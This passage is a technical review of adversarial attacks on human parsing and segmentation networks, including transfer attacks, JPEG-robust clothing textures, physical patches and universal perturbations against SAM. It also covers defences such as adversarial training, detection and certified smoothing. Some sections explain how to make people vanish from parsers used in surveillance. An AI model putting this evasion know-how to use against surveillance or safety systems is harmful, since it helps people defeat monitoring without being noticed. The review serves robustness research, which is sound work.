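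The last column weakens the case for SegTrans. All the attacks had the same limit of 8 steps, but SegTrans used almost all of it nearly everywhere, while PGD used less than half. Some of SegTrans's lead may therefore come from larger changes rather than from the fragments. Size can't be the whole explanation, because EBAD did far better than PGD with changes of the same size as PGD's. Running PGD with larger steps would show how much of the gap remains.

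The attacker in these tests doesn't need the target's weights or gradients, only a surrogate that labels the same kind of picture with the same classes. Song and colleagues did not test transfer between different label sets. All their networks are convolutional, and none is a human parser. CE2P and SCHP both use ResNet-101, so one would probably be a good surrogate for the other. SCHNet has a different backbone, so attacking it would be a much more informative test of transfer.

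### Transfer within the Segment Anything family

SAM and its successors are attractive surrogates because their weights are public. In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) computed one universal perturbation on SAM 3 from 100 images, with a budget of 8/255. They then added it to images given to SAM 3.1 without further optimisation. Across five datasets, the average precision of the outlines fell from 45.75% to 13.66%, a relative drop of 70%. The relative drop on SAM 3 itself was 68%, so the attack was no less effective on the newer model.

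That is an easy case because SAM 3.1 is closely related to SAM 3, with the same text prompts and the same kind of presence estimate. Zhou and colleagues also report transfer between SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3, a smaller model derived from the family. Neither paper tests transfer from SAM 3 to an ordinary segmentation network.

Attacks have more difficulty with larger changes in model design. *Vanish into Thin Air* reports a gap between the performance of existing attacks on SAM and on SAM 2, and attributes it to the way prompts guide the newer model and to the links between successive video frames. Two later studies recomputed the paper's own attack, UAP-SAM2, on SAM 3 as a baseline and got contradictory results. Wang and colleagues found that average precision fell only from 59.43% to 56.82%, while Zhou and colleagues found that mIoU fell from 81.65% to 11.58%.

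The two studies use different metrics and prompts, but the amount of optimisation probably matters more. Wang and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 and made one pass over 100 images, while Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 10/255 and made 15 passes over 1,500 frames. An attack that looks weak on a new model may not have run for long enough.

Attackers face a further obstacle when they don't know what prompt the user will give. *MBA* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) attacked models that outline whatever a sentence describes, and counted an attack as successful if the predicted outline covered less than 30% of the object's true area. Even when the attacker had the model's weights and a budget of 16/255, perturbations computed with point prompts succeeded in fewer than 6% of cases once the user typed a description. Perturbations computed with several descriptions of the objects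 in a picture succeeded in 82% of cases on one model and dataset, although the test used other descriptions. A human parsing model always uses the same list of classes, so its attacker does not have to guess a prompt.

For parsers, it matters more whether an attack on a public backbone also breaks the models built on it. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures (2025)* notes that earlier attacks push the features of SAM's encoder away from their original values, but that their effect on downstream models is not guaranteed and has rarely been verified. SCHNet would be the natural test because it uses frozen SAM and CLIP encoders, but I found no results from such a test.

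### FashionAdv and JPEG compression

An attacker who has the model's weights may still not control the file that the network receives, which may have been compressed. JPEG compression represents each small block of the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. PGD's perturbation varies from pixel to pixel, so the rounding may remove much of it.

FashionAdv, the attack by Treu and colleagues, allows for this while it computes the perturbation. The parser SCHP first finds the clothing by combining the labels for upper clothes, dresses, coats, pants, skirts and jumpsuits. The program then picks the most similar of 140 fashion images and blends its texture into the clothing. Faces, hair, hands and background stay as they were. Over 200 iterations, FashionAdv adjusts the texture to solve

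$$\min_{\tilde x}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal T}\big[\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}(t(\tilde x)) + L_{\text{nat}}(\tilde x)\big].$$

Here *x̃* is the altered picture and *t* a random transformation. *L*<sub>adv</sub> is low when YOLACT, the person segmenter being attacked, no longer finds the people, and *L*<sub>nat</sub> is low when the picture looks like the original and the clothing like real fabric. The weight α balances the two. At each iteration, the program tilts the view, blurs the picture, shifts its colours, adds noise and applies an approximation of JPEG, so the texture has to work on average over many damaged copies. SegTrans similarly averages over fragments to attack an unknown network.

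Treu and colleagues tested FashionAdv on the same 1,000 Microsoft COCO photographs as the older attacks. Lower average precision again means a stronger attack.

| Average precision | Uncompressed | JPEG quality 100 | Quality 80 | Quality 40 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 58.37 | 58.36 | 57.89 | 56.96 | 40.65 |
| PGD | 3.74 | 4.70 | 56.05 | 61.66 | 45.65 |
| FashionAdv | 18.40 | 18.52 | 19.90 | 20.49 | 20.82 |

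PGD is by far the strongest attack on an uncompressed picture. After compression to quality 80, it is barely stronger than random noise, while FashionAdv loses only 1.5 points. The scores at quality 10 are harder to interpret because random noise also becomes more damaging, probably because such heavy compression makes YOLACT miss people by itself.

The random transformations explain most of FashionAdv's resilience. Treu and colleagues also computed textures without them and then edited the pictures in two strengths.

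| Average precision after editing | Without random transformations | With random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild scaling | 44.94 | 19.93 |
| Mild blur | 50.45 | 20.75 |
| Mild colour change | 21.88 | 19.12 |
| Mild noise | 23.72 | 18.04 |
| Strong scaling | 48.10 | 23.50 |
| Strong blur | 51.86 | 23.66 |
| Strong colour change | 29.35 | 22.93 |
| Strong noise | 49.06 | 19.23 |

Without the transformations, a mild blur undoes most of the attack, so looking like fabric is not enough to make a fashion texture robust. Leaving out only the JPEG step had a smaller effect, raising the score to 33 at low quality settings. The JPEG step used quality settings from 18 to 22, but the finished texture also worked at 10, 80 and 100.

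The comparison with PGD is uneven in two ways. Treu and colleagues did not compute PGD over random transformations, so their results don't show whether an ordinary small perturbation could survive compression too. FashionAdv also has no fixed limit on how much it can change the clothing's colours. A structural similarity score of 0.958, where 1 means identical, suggests the pictures as a whole still resemble the originals, but the score includes the pixels the attack didn't change.

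Attacking only YOLACT's classification part left an average precision of 36.75, compared with 18.40 when the attack also targeted the outlines.

FashionAdv requires YOLACT's weights, and Treu and colleagues note that it fails if the parser, SCHP, cannot find the clothing. This dependence would not protect SCHP itself from a similar attack, because the attacker can find the clothing in the original picture before changing it. Nobody appears to have tried such an attack, or tested whether the textures fool a segmenter other than the one they were computed on.

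Some perturbations survive image processing without being designed to. Song and colleagues added Gaussian noise to pictures attacked with SegTrans, and the target model's mIoU hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues applied simulated splashes and changes in colour saturation to attacked pictures, and the mIoU of SAM 3 stayed below 15%. These edits leave the fine structure of a perturbation largely in place, whereas JPEG compression and blurring remove it, so the results are weak evidence of whether an attack would survive an upload.

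There also seems to be no compression test of HPattack. Its perturbations change colour values by at most 8 steps out of 255 and were not computed to survive JPEG, so PGD's result on YOLACT suggests that compression would weaken them. It is hard to guess how much less effective the attack would be, because CE2P and SCHP may fail at budgets far smaller than 8/255, and what is left of the perturbation could still be enough to fool them.

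### Printed patterns and pedestrian attributes

A pattern on real clothing folds with the cloth, and its lighting, distance from the camera and viewing angle vary. Treu and colleagues included tilted views among their transformations partly so that others could extend the method to physical objects, but they only tested it digitally.

Treu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which researchers printed adversarial patterns on posters and T-shirts to hide people from detectors. A detector draws a box around each person and, like YOLACT, drops anyone whose score is too low. To hide someone from a parser, the print would also have to change the labels of the face, the legs and other areas it doesn't cover, so success against a detector is weak evidence that a print would fool a parser. Treu and colleagues object that these prints look extremely unnatural, which matters to anyone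 who also wants to avoid being noticed by people.

*Adversarial Semantic and Label Perturbation Attack for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) contains the physical test closest to human parsing. It attacks PromptPAR, a CLIP-based model that lists attributes such as long hair, trousers or a backpack for the whole picture. The attack swaps attributes within the same part of the body, such as one kind of upper clothing for another, so the false description stays plausible. A parser that confused "coat" with "upper clothes" would make a similar mistake, but at particular pixels.

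The attack reduced PromptPAR's accuracy on the pedestrian dataset PETA from 82.84% to 29.02% when the same digital perturbation, of at most 10/255, was added to every picture. A small digital patch with no limit on its colours reduced accuracy to 34.16%. For the physical test, three people held printed patches and were photographed from the front, back and side. Accuracy was 68.78% without a patch and 57.72% with one.

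The drop of 11 points is much smaller than the digital one, and the patch may not have caused all of it. Only 12 of the 139 photographs show people without a patch, so the baseline is very small. The paper describes no control in which people held an ordinary print of the same size. Any sheet of paper covers some clothing and looks like something the person is carrying, which is one of the attributes. The model also made mistakes about jeans and shoes in photographs without a patch.

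The attacker needed PromptPAR's weights to compute the patch. The paper tested transfer only for the digital perturbation, on the dataset MSP60K:

| Accuracy on MSP60K (%) | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPAR, used to compute the perturbation | 53.62 | 33.20 |
| VTB, another Transformer model | 49.81 | 48.44 |
| MambaPAR, a model with a different architecture | 47.34 | 47.39 |

The perturbation did carry over to other pictures. The one computed on PETA reduced PromptPAR's accuracy on the PA100K dataset to 29.30%, while one computed on PA100K itself reduced it only to 36.34%. This may be because PromptPAR keeps most of CLIP's weights fixed and adjusts only a few parameters for each dataset. As with SegTrans, sharing a backbone with the target model seems to help the attacker more than having pictures from the target dataset.

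A general search of preprints found no physical attack on a human parser, though one may exist. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests on street scenes, the damage from a small digital patch spread much further in PSANet, which uses attention, than in PSPNet, whose pooling method the human parser CE2P adopted. A badge on a coat might therefore spoil only the labels around it in one parser and most of the label map in another. Folds and lighting would weaken the pattern in either case.

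## Can a human parser be made robust?

No one seems to have shown that a human parser can be made robust. On general segmentation tasks, the best defended networks still label most pixels correctly at a perturbation budget of 8/255, although they miss many small objects. Their robustness comes from adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Earlier adversarially trained networks also looked robust until stronger attacks reduced their accuracy to zero.

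### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The developer attacks a batch of pictures using the network's current weights, computes the loss between the new predictions and the correct labels, and updates the weights. A coat in an attacked picture keeps the label "coat", so the network has to learn features that the perturbation can't easily change. The next batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed.

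Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so in practice it is approximated with a few steps of PGD. If those steps produce only weak attacks, the network learns to resist only weak attacks. Gu and colleagues conclude that both training and testing are hard for segmentation because an effective attack takes many steps.

Each attack step in adversarial training adds a forward and backward pass through the network. Croce and colleagues put the computation for training with *k* attack steps at *k* + 1 times that of normal training. Human parsers typically train for about 150 epochs, or 4.6 million passes on LIP's 30,462 training images. A five-step attack would raise that to 27.4 million.

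A loss that improves attacks does not necessarily improve training. Croce and colleagues tried their own attack losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. The gradient of the Jensen-Shannon divergence vanishes at pixels the model badly misclassifies. This helps an attacker, who has already succeeded there, but those pixels most need correcting during training.

### DDC-AT and the plateau that wasn't the bottom

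*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) reports the first thorough attempt at adversarial training for segmentation. The baseline trains on batches of half clean and half attacked images to keep the network accurate on both. The attack is BIM with three steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

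Their main method, DDC-AT, adds two temporary branches to the network. If an attack changes the predicted label of a pixel, an auxiliary branch learns to label the clean version of that pixel. The main branch handles the other clean pixels and all attacked ones. A mask branch learns to predict which of these two branches should handle each clean pixel. As training goes on, fewer labels change under attack, so almost all pixels end up in the main branch. The developer then discards the auxiliary and mask branches, so the finished network is no slower than a normal one.

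Xu and colleagues tested PSPNet on PASCAL VOC with BIM.

| mIoU (%) | Unaltered | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 76.9 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Half clean, half attacked | 74.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 |
| DDC-AT | 76.0 | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 |

The two-step column overstates robustness, because BIM starts at the original picture and two steps of 0.01 can use only two thirds of the perturbation budget. Xu and colleagues also ran 10 and 20 steps, found that the mIoU stayed within 2.5 points of its six-step value, and took this as a sign that the scores had reached their lower bound.

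Under SEA, an ensemble of attacks by Croce and colleagues, DDC-AT's pixel accuracy and mIoU on PASCAL VOC both fell to 0.0% at a perturbation size of 8/255. The half-and-half baseline fell to 0.0% at just 4/255.

DDC-AT may still help somewhat against an attacker who doesn't have the model's weights. When Xu and colleagues computed the perturbation on another adversarially trained network, DDC-AT had an mIoU of 46.1% after six steps of BIM, compared with 6.0% for the undefended PSPNet. But six steps of BIM are a weak attack in this setting too, so the 46.1% may be as misleading as the white-box figures were.

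### Half clean pictures, no robustness

DDC-AT was not the only defense that failed. Halmosi and colleagues compared networks trained on batches in which half the images were attacked with networks trained only on attacked images. The PSPNets in the table were trained with three-step attacks where the published methods used them, and were tested on each image with the most damaging of ten attacks at 8/255. Each cell gives the score on unaltered images, then the score under attack.

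| PSPNet on PASCAL VOC (%) | Pixel accuracy | Accuracy on object pixels | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 91.85 / 0.00 | 87.63 / 0.00 | 68.87 / 0.00 |
| DDC-AT | 91.42 / 0.00 | 86.98 / 0.00 | 67.53 / 0.00 |
| PGD, half attacked | 91.23 / 0.51 | 86.71 / 0.04 | 66.73 / 0.06 |
| SegPGD, half attacked | 88.19 / 0.19 | 67.34 / 0.00 | 51.59 / 0.02 |
| PGD, all attacked | 79.26 / 39.25 | 40.59 / 8.15 | 24.31 / 5.37 |
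| SegPGD, all attacked | 79.12 / 46.15 | 38.46 / 9.06 | 23.27 / 5.88 |

Every network trained on clean images half the time ended with robustness near zero. This is probably because training on clean images keeps reinforcing features that are accurate but fragile, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also compares only two proportions of clean images. Halmosi and colleagues wanted to try others, but doing so would have taken too much computation.

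Training only on attacked pictures isn't enough either. It reduced these PSPNets' object accuracy on unattacked pictures by more than half. Researchers in image classification have long known that making a model more robust tends to lower its accuracy, and Halmosi and colleagues were suspicious of earlier segmentation defences because they seemed to lower it so little.

### How the background flatters a defence

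The 46.15% in the first column of the table's last row is a poor result, because labeling every pixel "background" would score 74% on this dataset. On object pixels, the PSPNet scores only 9.06%.

The mIoU is less misleading, but the PSPNet still scores only slightly above a blank map. A blank map has an IoU of 74% for background and zero for the other 20 classes, which gives an mIoU of 3.5%, compared with 5.88% for the PSPNet.

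This matters even more for pictures of people than for general scenes. Virtual try-on depends on labelling the clothes correctly, so a parser that still labels the wall behind the customer correctly under attack but loses the coat is useless for it. Someone who wants to disappear from a surveillance system wants the parser to label them as background, which is also HPattack's target label. A defence that biases the network towards background would therefore raise its pixel accuracy while making this attack easier. A defended parser needs a separate score for the person's pixels, alongside the background IoU.

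### PIR-AT starts from a robust classifier

Segmentation networks usually begin with a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Such a backbone is normally not robust at all. Croce and colleagues replaced it with a publicly available one trained on attacked ImageNet pictures, and then trained the whole segmentation network on attacked pictures. They call this PIR-AT, for pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training. The layers after the backbone start from random weights as usual.

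Every image in every training batch was attacked with PGD at 4/255, using ordinary cross-entropy as the attack's loss. The table gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU under SEA. All the networks in it were trained against five-step attacks.

| Accuracy / mIoU (%) | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, UPerNet, normal start, 50 epochs | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
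| PASCAL VOC, UPerNet, normal start, 300 epochs | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |
| PASCAL VOC, UPerNet, PIR-AT, 50 epochs | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| PASCAL VOC, PSPNet, PIR-AT, 50 epochs | 90.6 / 68.9 | 81.5 / 47.7 | 50.6 / 11.2 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet, normal start, 128 epochs | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 24.5 / 3.3 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet, PIR-AT, 128 epochs | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |

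On PASCAL VOC, 50 epochs of PIR-AT give almost the same result as 300 epochs from a normal start. The robust backbone thus cuts training by five sixths but does not improve on the result of long training. This saving does not account for the training of the robust classifier itself. The ADE20K results do not include a longer run from a normal start, so it is unclear whether the difference there would also close.

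The PASCAL VOC network labels 71.7% of pixels correctly under attack at 8/255, slightly less than a blank map would. Its mIoU of 34.6% is about ten times that of a blank map, and only this measure shows that the robustness is real. On ADE20K, accuracy at 4/255 is 55.5%, but mIoU is only 17.2%.

Unlike DDC-AT, these networks also held up in a second evaluation. Halmosi and colleagues tested two of them with their ten attacks at 8/255. The larger one labeled 70.57% of pixels correctly, compared with 71.0% in the original test, and its mIoU was 32.66% instead of 36.4%. The two groups prepared the images differently, which may account for some of the gap. The networks' remaining weakness was that they missed small objects.

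The PSPNet row is the most relevant to existing parsers. CE2P takes its context pooling from PSPNet, and both CE2P and SCHP use a ResNet, like this PSPNet. At 8/255, the PSPNet has an mIoU of 11.2%, about a third of the UPerNet's. The UPerNet has a newer backbone, ConvNeXt-T, whose robust version also classifies attacked ImageNet images more accurately than the ResNet's (49.5% against 35.0% at 4/255). The two networks also differ in their other layers, so the backbone may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who applied PIR-AT to CE2P without changing its architecture should probably expect an mIoU closer to 11% than to 35%, and LIP's fine classes could lower it further.

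### Training with EroSeg

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (January 2026) introduces EroSeg, an attack that starts with uncertain pixels, and uses it to generate training images. The paper trains DeepLabV3 and PSPNet with three and seven steps, and compares EroSeg with four other attacks used for the same purpose.

The table shows results for DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC after training with seven-step attacks. All tests used a perturbation budget of 8/255. C&W is an older attack designed for classifiers.

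| mIoU (%), by training attack | Unaltered | C&W | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.23 | 12.91 | 8.60 | 5.50 |
| PGD | 65.84 | 52.63 | 38.01 | 25.13 |
| SegPGD | 67.94 | 52.26 | 36.86 | 24.55 |
| CosPGD | 66.07 | 51.57 | 37.22 | 25.08 |
| RP-PGD | 69.28 | 52.77 | 39.06 | 26.01 |
| EroSeg | 71.49 | 54.62 | 39.88 | 26.59 |

EroSeg scores best in every column except the one for unaltered pictures, where the undefended network does better. Its lead over plain PGD is 5.7 points on unaltered pictures but 1.5 points under a 20-step attack. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. When Xu and colleagues trained their networks twice, the standard deviation of the mIoU under six-step attacks was as high as 4.0 points, so some of the differences between these rows may be due to chance.

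The tests are the larger problem, since they use C&W and at most 20 steps of PGD, which is close to the testing that made DDC-AT look robust. Going from 10 to 20 steps cuts EroSeg's score by a third, from 39.88% to 26.59%, and nothing suggests that it would stop falling with more steps. The training objective also adds the loss on clean pictures to the loss on attacked ones, much like the mixture that failed in the tests by Halmosi and colleagues. The paper does not include a run of SEA on the trained networks, which would settle whether EroSeg training fails in the same way.

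### Detecting or removing the perturbation

A system could try to detect an attack and reject the picture, rather than resist the attack. Halmosi and colleagues describe two proposals for doing this by checking for predictions that don't fit together. Klingner and colleagues check whether a network's outputs for several tasks are consistent. Bär and colleagues run several models side by side and train one to differ from another, so that a perturbation made for one is less likely to have the same effect on both.

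CE2P would lend itself to such a check because it outputs an edge map as well as a label map. If the label map puts a boundary through the middle of the coat and the edge map shows none there, something may be wrong. An attacker who knows about the check can include it in the loss. If *D* measures the disagreement between the two outputs, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta),$$

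where λ sets how much weight consistency gets. Erasing the whole person might be the easiest case, since an empty edge map and a label map full of background agree perfectly.

This kind of detection therefore comes with no guarantee. Halmosi and colleagues consider it useful in practice but not a hard defence, because one perturbation can mislead several tasks or models at once. The designers of these detectors also note this problem. Xu and colleagues add that even when a detector works, the user still lacks a correct label map.

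Other defences use a denoising network or a filter to clean the picture before it reaches the parsing network. According to Croce and colleagues, the designers of these defences tested them only against limited attacks, and stronger attacks have defeated similar defences for classifiers. The JPEG results on YOLACT fit this pattern, since compression hardly weakened FashionAdv, an attack designed with compression in mind.

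### Certified smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change a label. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for classifiers in 2019. Applied to a parser, it adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, parses each copy and gives every pixel its most frequent label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and a pixel gets its top label with probability *p* > 1/2, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

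$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change that label, where Φ<sup>-1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An attacker who knows everything about the defence gains nothing within this radius. The program can only estimate *p* from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. It covers the stability of the label and not its correctness: a shoe that the smoothed parser calls a sock can have a perfectly valid certificate.

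The guarantee is weak against whole-image attacks because the radius limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which grows with the number of values changed. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. Changing all 691,200 colour values of a 480 by 480 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 26. The certificate therefore covers a change to every value of only about 0.18/255, less than a fifth of one colour step, or a change of 8/255 to about 340 values, some 110 pixels. Even this small guarantee is useful, since undefended networks already mislabel many pixels at 0.25/255, but it is far below the perturbation sizes in the tables above.

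The parser also has to work on very noisy pictures, since σ = 0.25 corresponds to about 64 colour steps. At the edge of a sleeve, where the noise can easily change the label, *p* may be too low for any useful radius, and the program would have to abstain. Existing parsers handle noise badly even without such demands.

### Noise, fog and blur are a different problem

The LIP-C benchmark by Zhang and colleagues measures how much human parsers degrade under 16 corruptions, each at five severity levels. The mIoU of CE2P falls from 53.96% to 32.07% under Gaussian noise and averages 38.41% over all the corruptions.

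HeterAug, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, changes only the training pictures. For each one, a program picks two operations from a short list (equalising the histogram, reducing the number of colour levels, inverting bright colours, inverting all colours and sharpening), applies them in turn and blends the result with the original. The blend then passes through four small network blocks of the form

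$$B(x)=x+\beta F(x,\theta),$$

whose weights θ are random and change with every batch. The parser thus sees each picture with odd colours and odd textures, but with every garment in its usual place.

| mIoU on LIP (%) | Clean | Average over corruptions | Gaussian noise | Contrast | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE2P | 53.96 | 38.41 | 32.07 | 31.62 | 37.75 |
| CE2P with HeterAug | 54.72 | 45.03 | 42.40 | 46.63 | 40.42 |
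| SCHP | 59.00 | 43.74 | 33.02 | 39.30 | 43.51 |
| SCHP with HeterAug | 58.34 | 49.15 | 46.06 | 50.34 | 46.02 |

The method recovers about 6.6 points for CE2P without reducing clean accuracy or increasing running time. The gain is largest for contrast corruption. None of the training operations shares a name with a test corruption, but histogram equalisation changes contrast, so training on it may explain some of that gain.

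An average over 80 fixed distortions doesn't show how a parser handles the worst perturbation within a budget. Zhang and colleagues ran a small PGD test on SCHP to check the worst case, but they don't state the budget.

| mIoU on LIP (%) | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCHP | 58.62 | 13.38 | 10.60 | 9.27 |
| SCHP with HeterAug | 57.95 | 18.97 | 14.56 | 11.76 |

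HeterAug's advantage shrinks from 5.6 points to 4.0 and then to 2.5 as the attack gets longer. Zhang and colleagues concede that the drop is still large and that parsers need a defence against attacks as well. Their method could still help with certification, because smoothing depends on a parser that copes with Gaussian noise.

### The test a defended parser would need

A search of preprints found no human parser trained on attacked pictures, though one may exist. Zhang and colleagues credit the older parser MMAN with "adversarial training", a term that can also mean training on attacked pictures. Here it refers to using a second network that learns to tell predicted label maps from real ones, as in a generative adversarial network. Xu and colleagues point out that this differs from training on attacked pictures and cannot guarantee any defence.

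The obvious experiment is to train CE2P or SCHP on LIP with PIR-AT, using only attacked pictures, at least five attack steps at 4/255, and a backbone from a robust ImageNet classifier. A second version should start from a normal backbone and train for longer, to show what the robust backbone contributes. Because SCHP refines its training labels with its own predictions, those predictions should come from unaltered pictures. Otherwise, errors caused by the attack would enter the labels.

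Newer parsers raise other difficulties. SCHNet keeps the weights of SAM and CLIP frozen, so adversarial training could change only the modules around them and would leave their fragile features unchanged. For a model like Sapiens2, pretrained on a billion images, a sixfold increase in computation may rule out attacking the images during pretraining. Attacking them only in the last stage of training would take less computation, but when this was tried on PASCAL VOC, a short run with two-step attacks, starting from a normally trained backbone, gave almost no robustness.

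The test should run SEA at several budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255, together with an attack that pushes the person's pixels towards the background label, as HPattack does. Croce and colleagues warn that SEA relies on gradients throughout and can overestimate the robustness of a defence that merely makes the gradients useless. The test should therefore also include transfer attacks, whose perturbations are computed on another parser and don't depend on the defended parser's gradients. Each version should be trained at least two or three times because results vary between training runs.

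The scores would have to include the mIoU over all 20 classes, the IoU of each class, the accuracy on the person's pixels and the average over single images, each next to the value for a blank map. A parser that keeps the coat, the legs and the face at 4/255 but loses the scarf would be good enough for only some uses. A table of which labels replace which would also show whether the legs are still labelled as the correct side.
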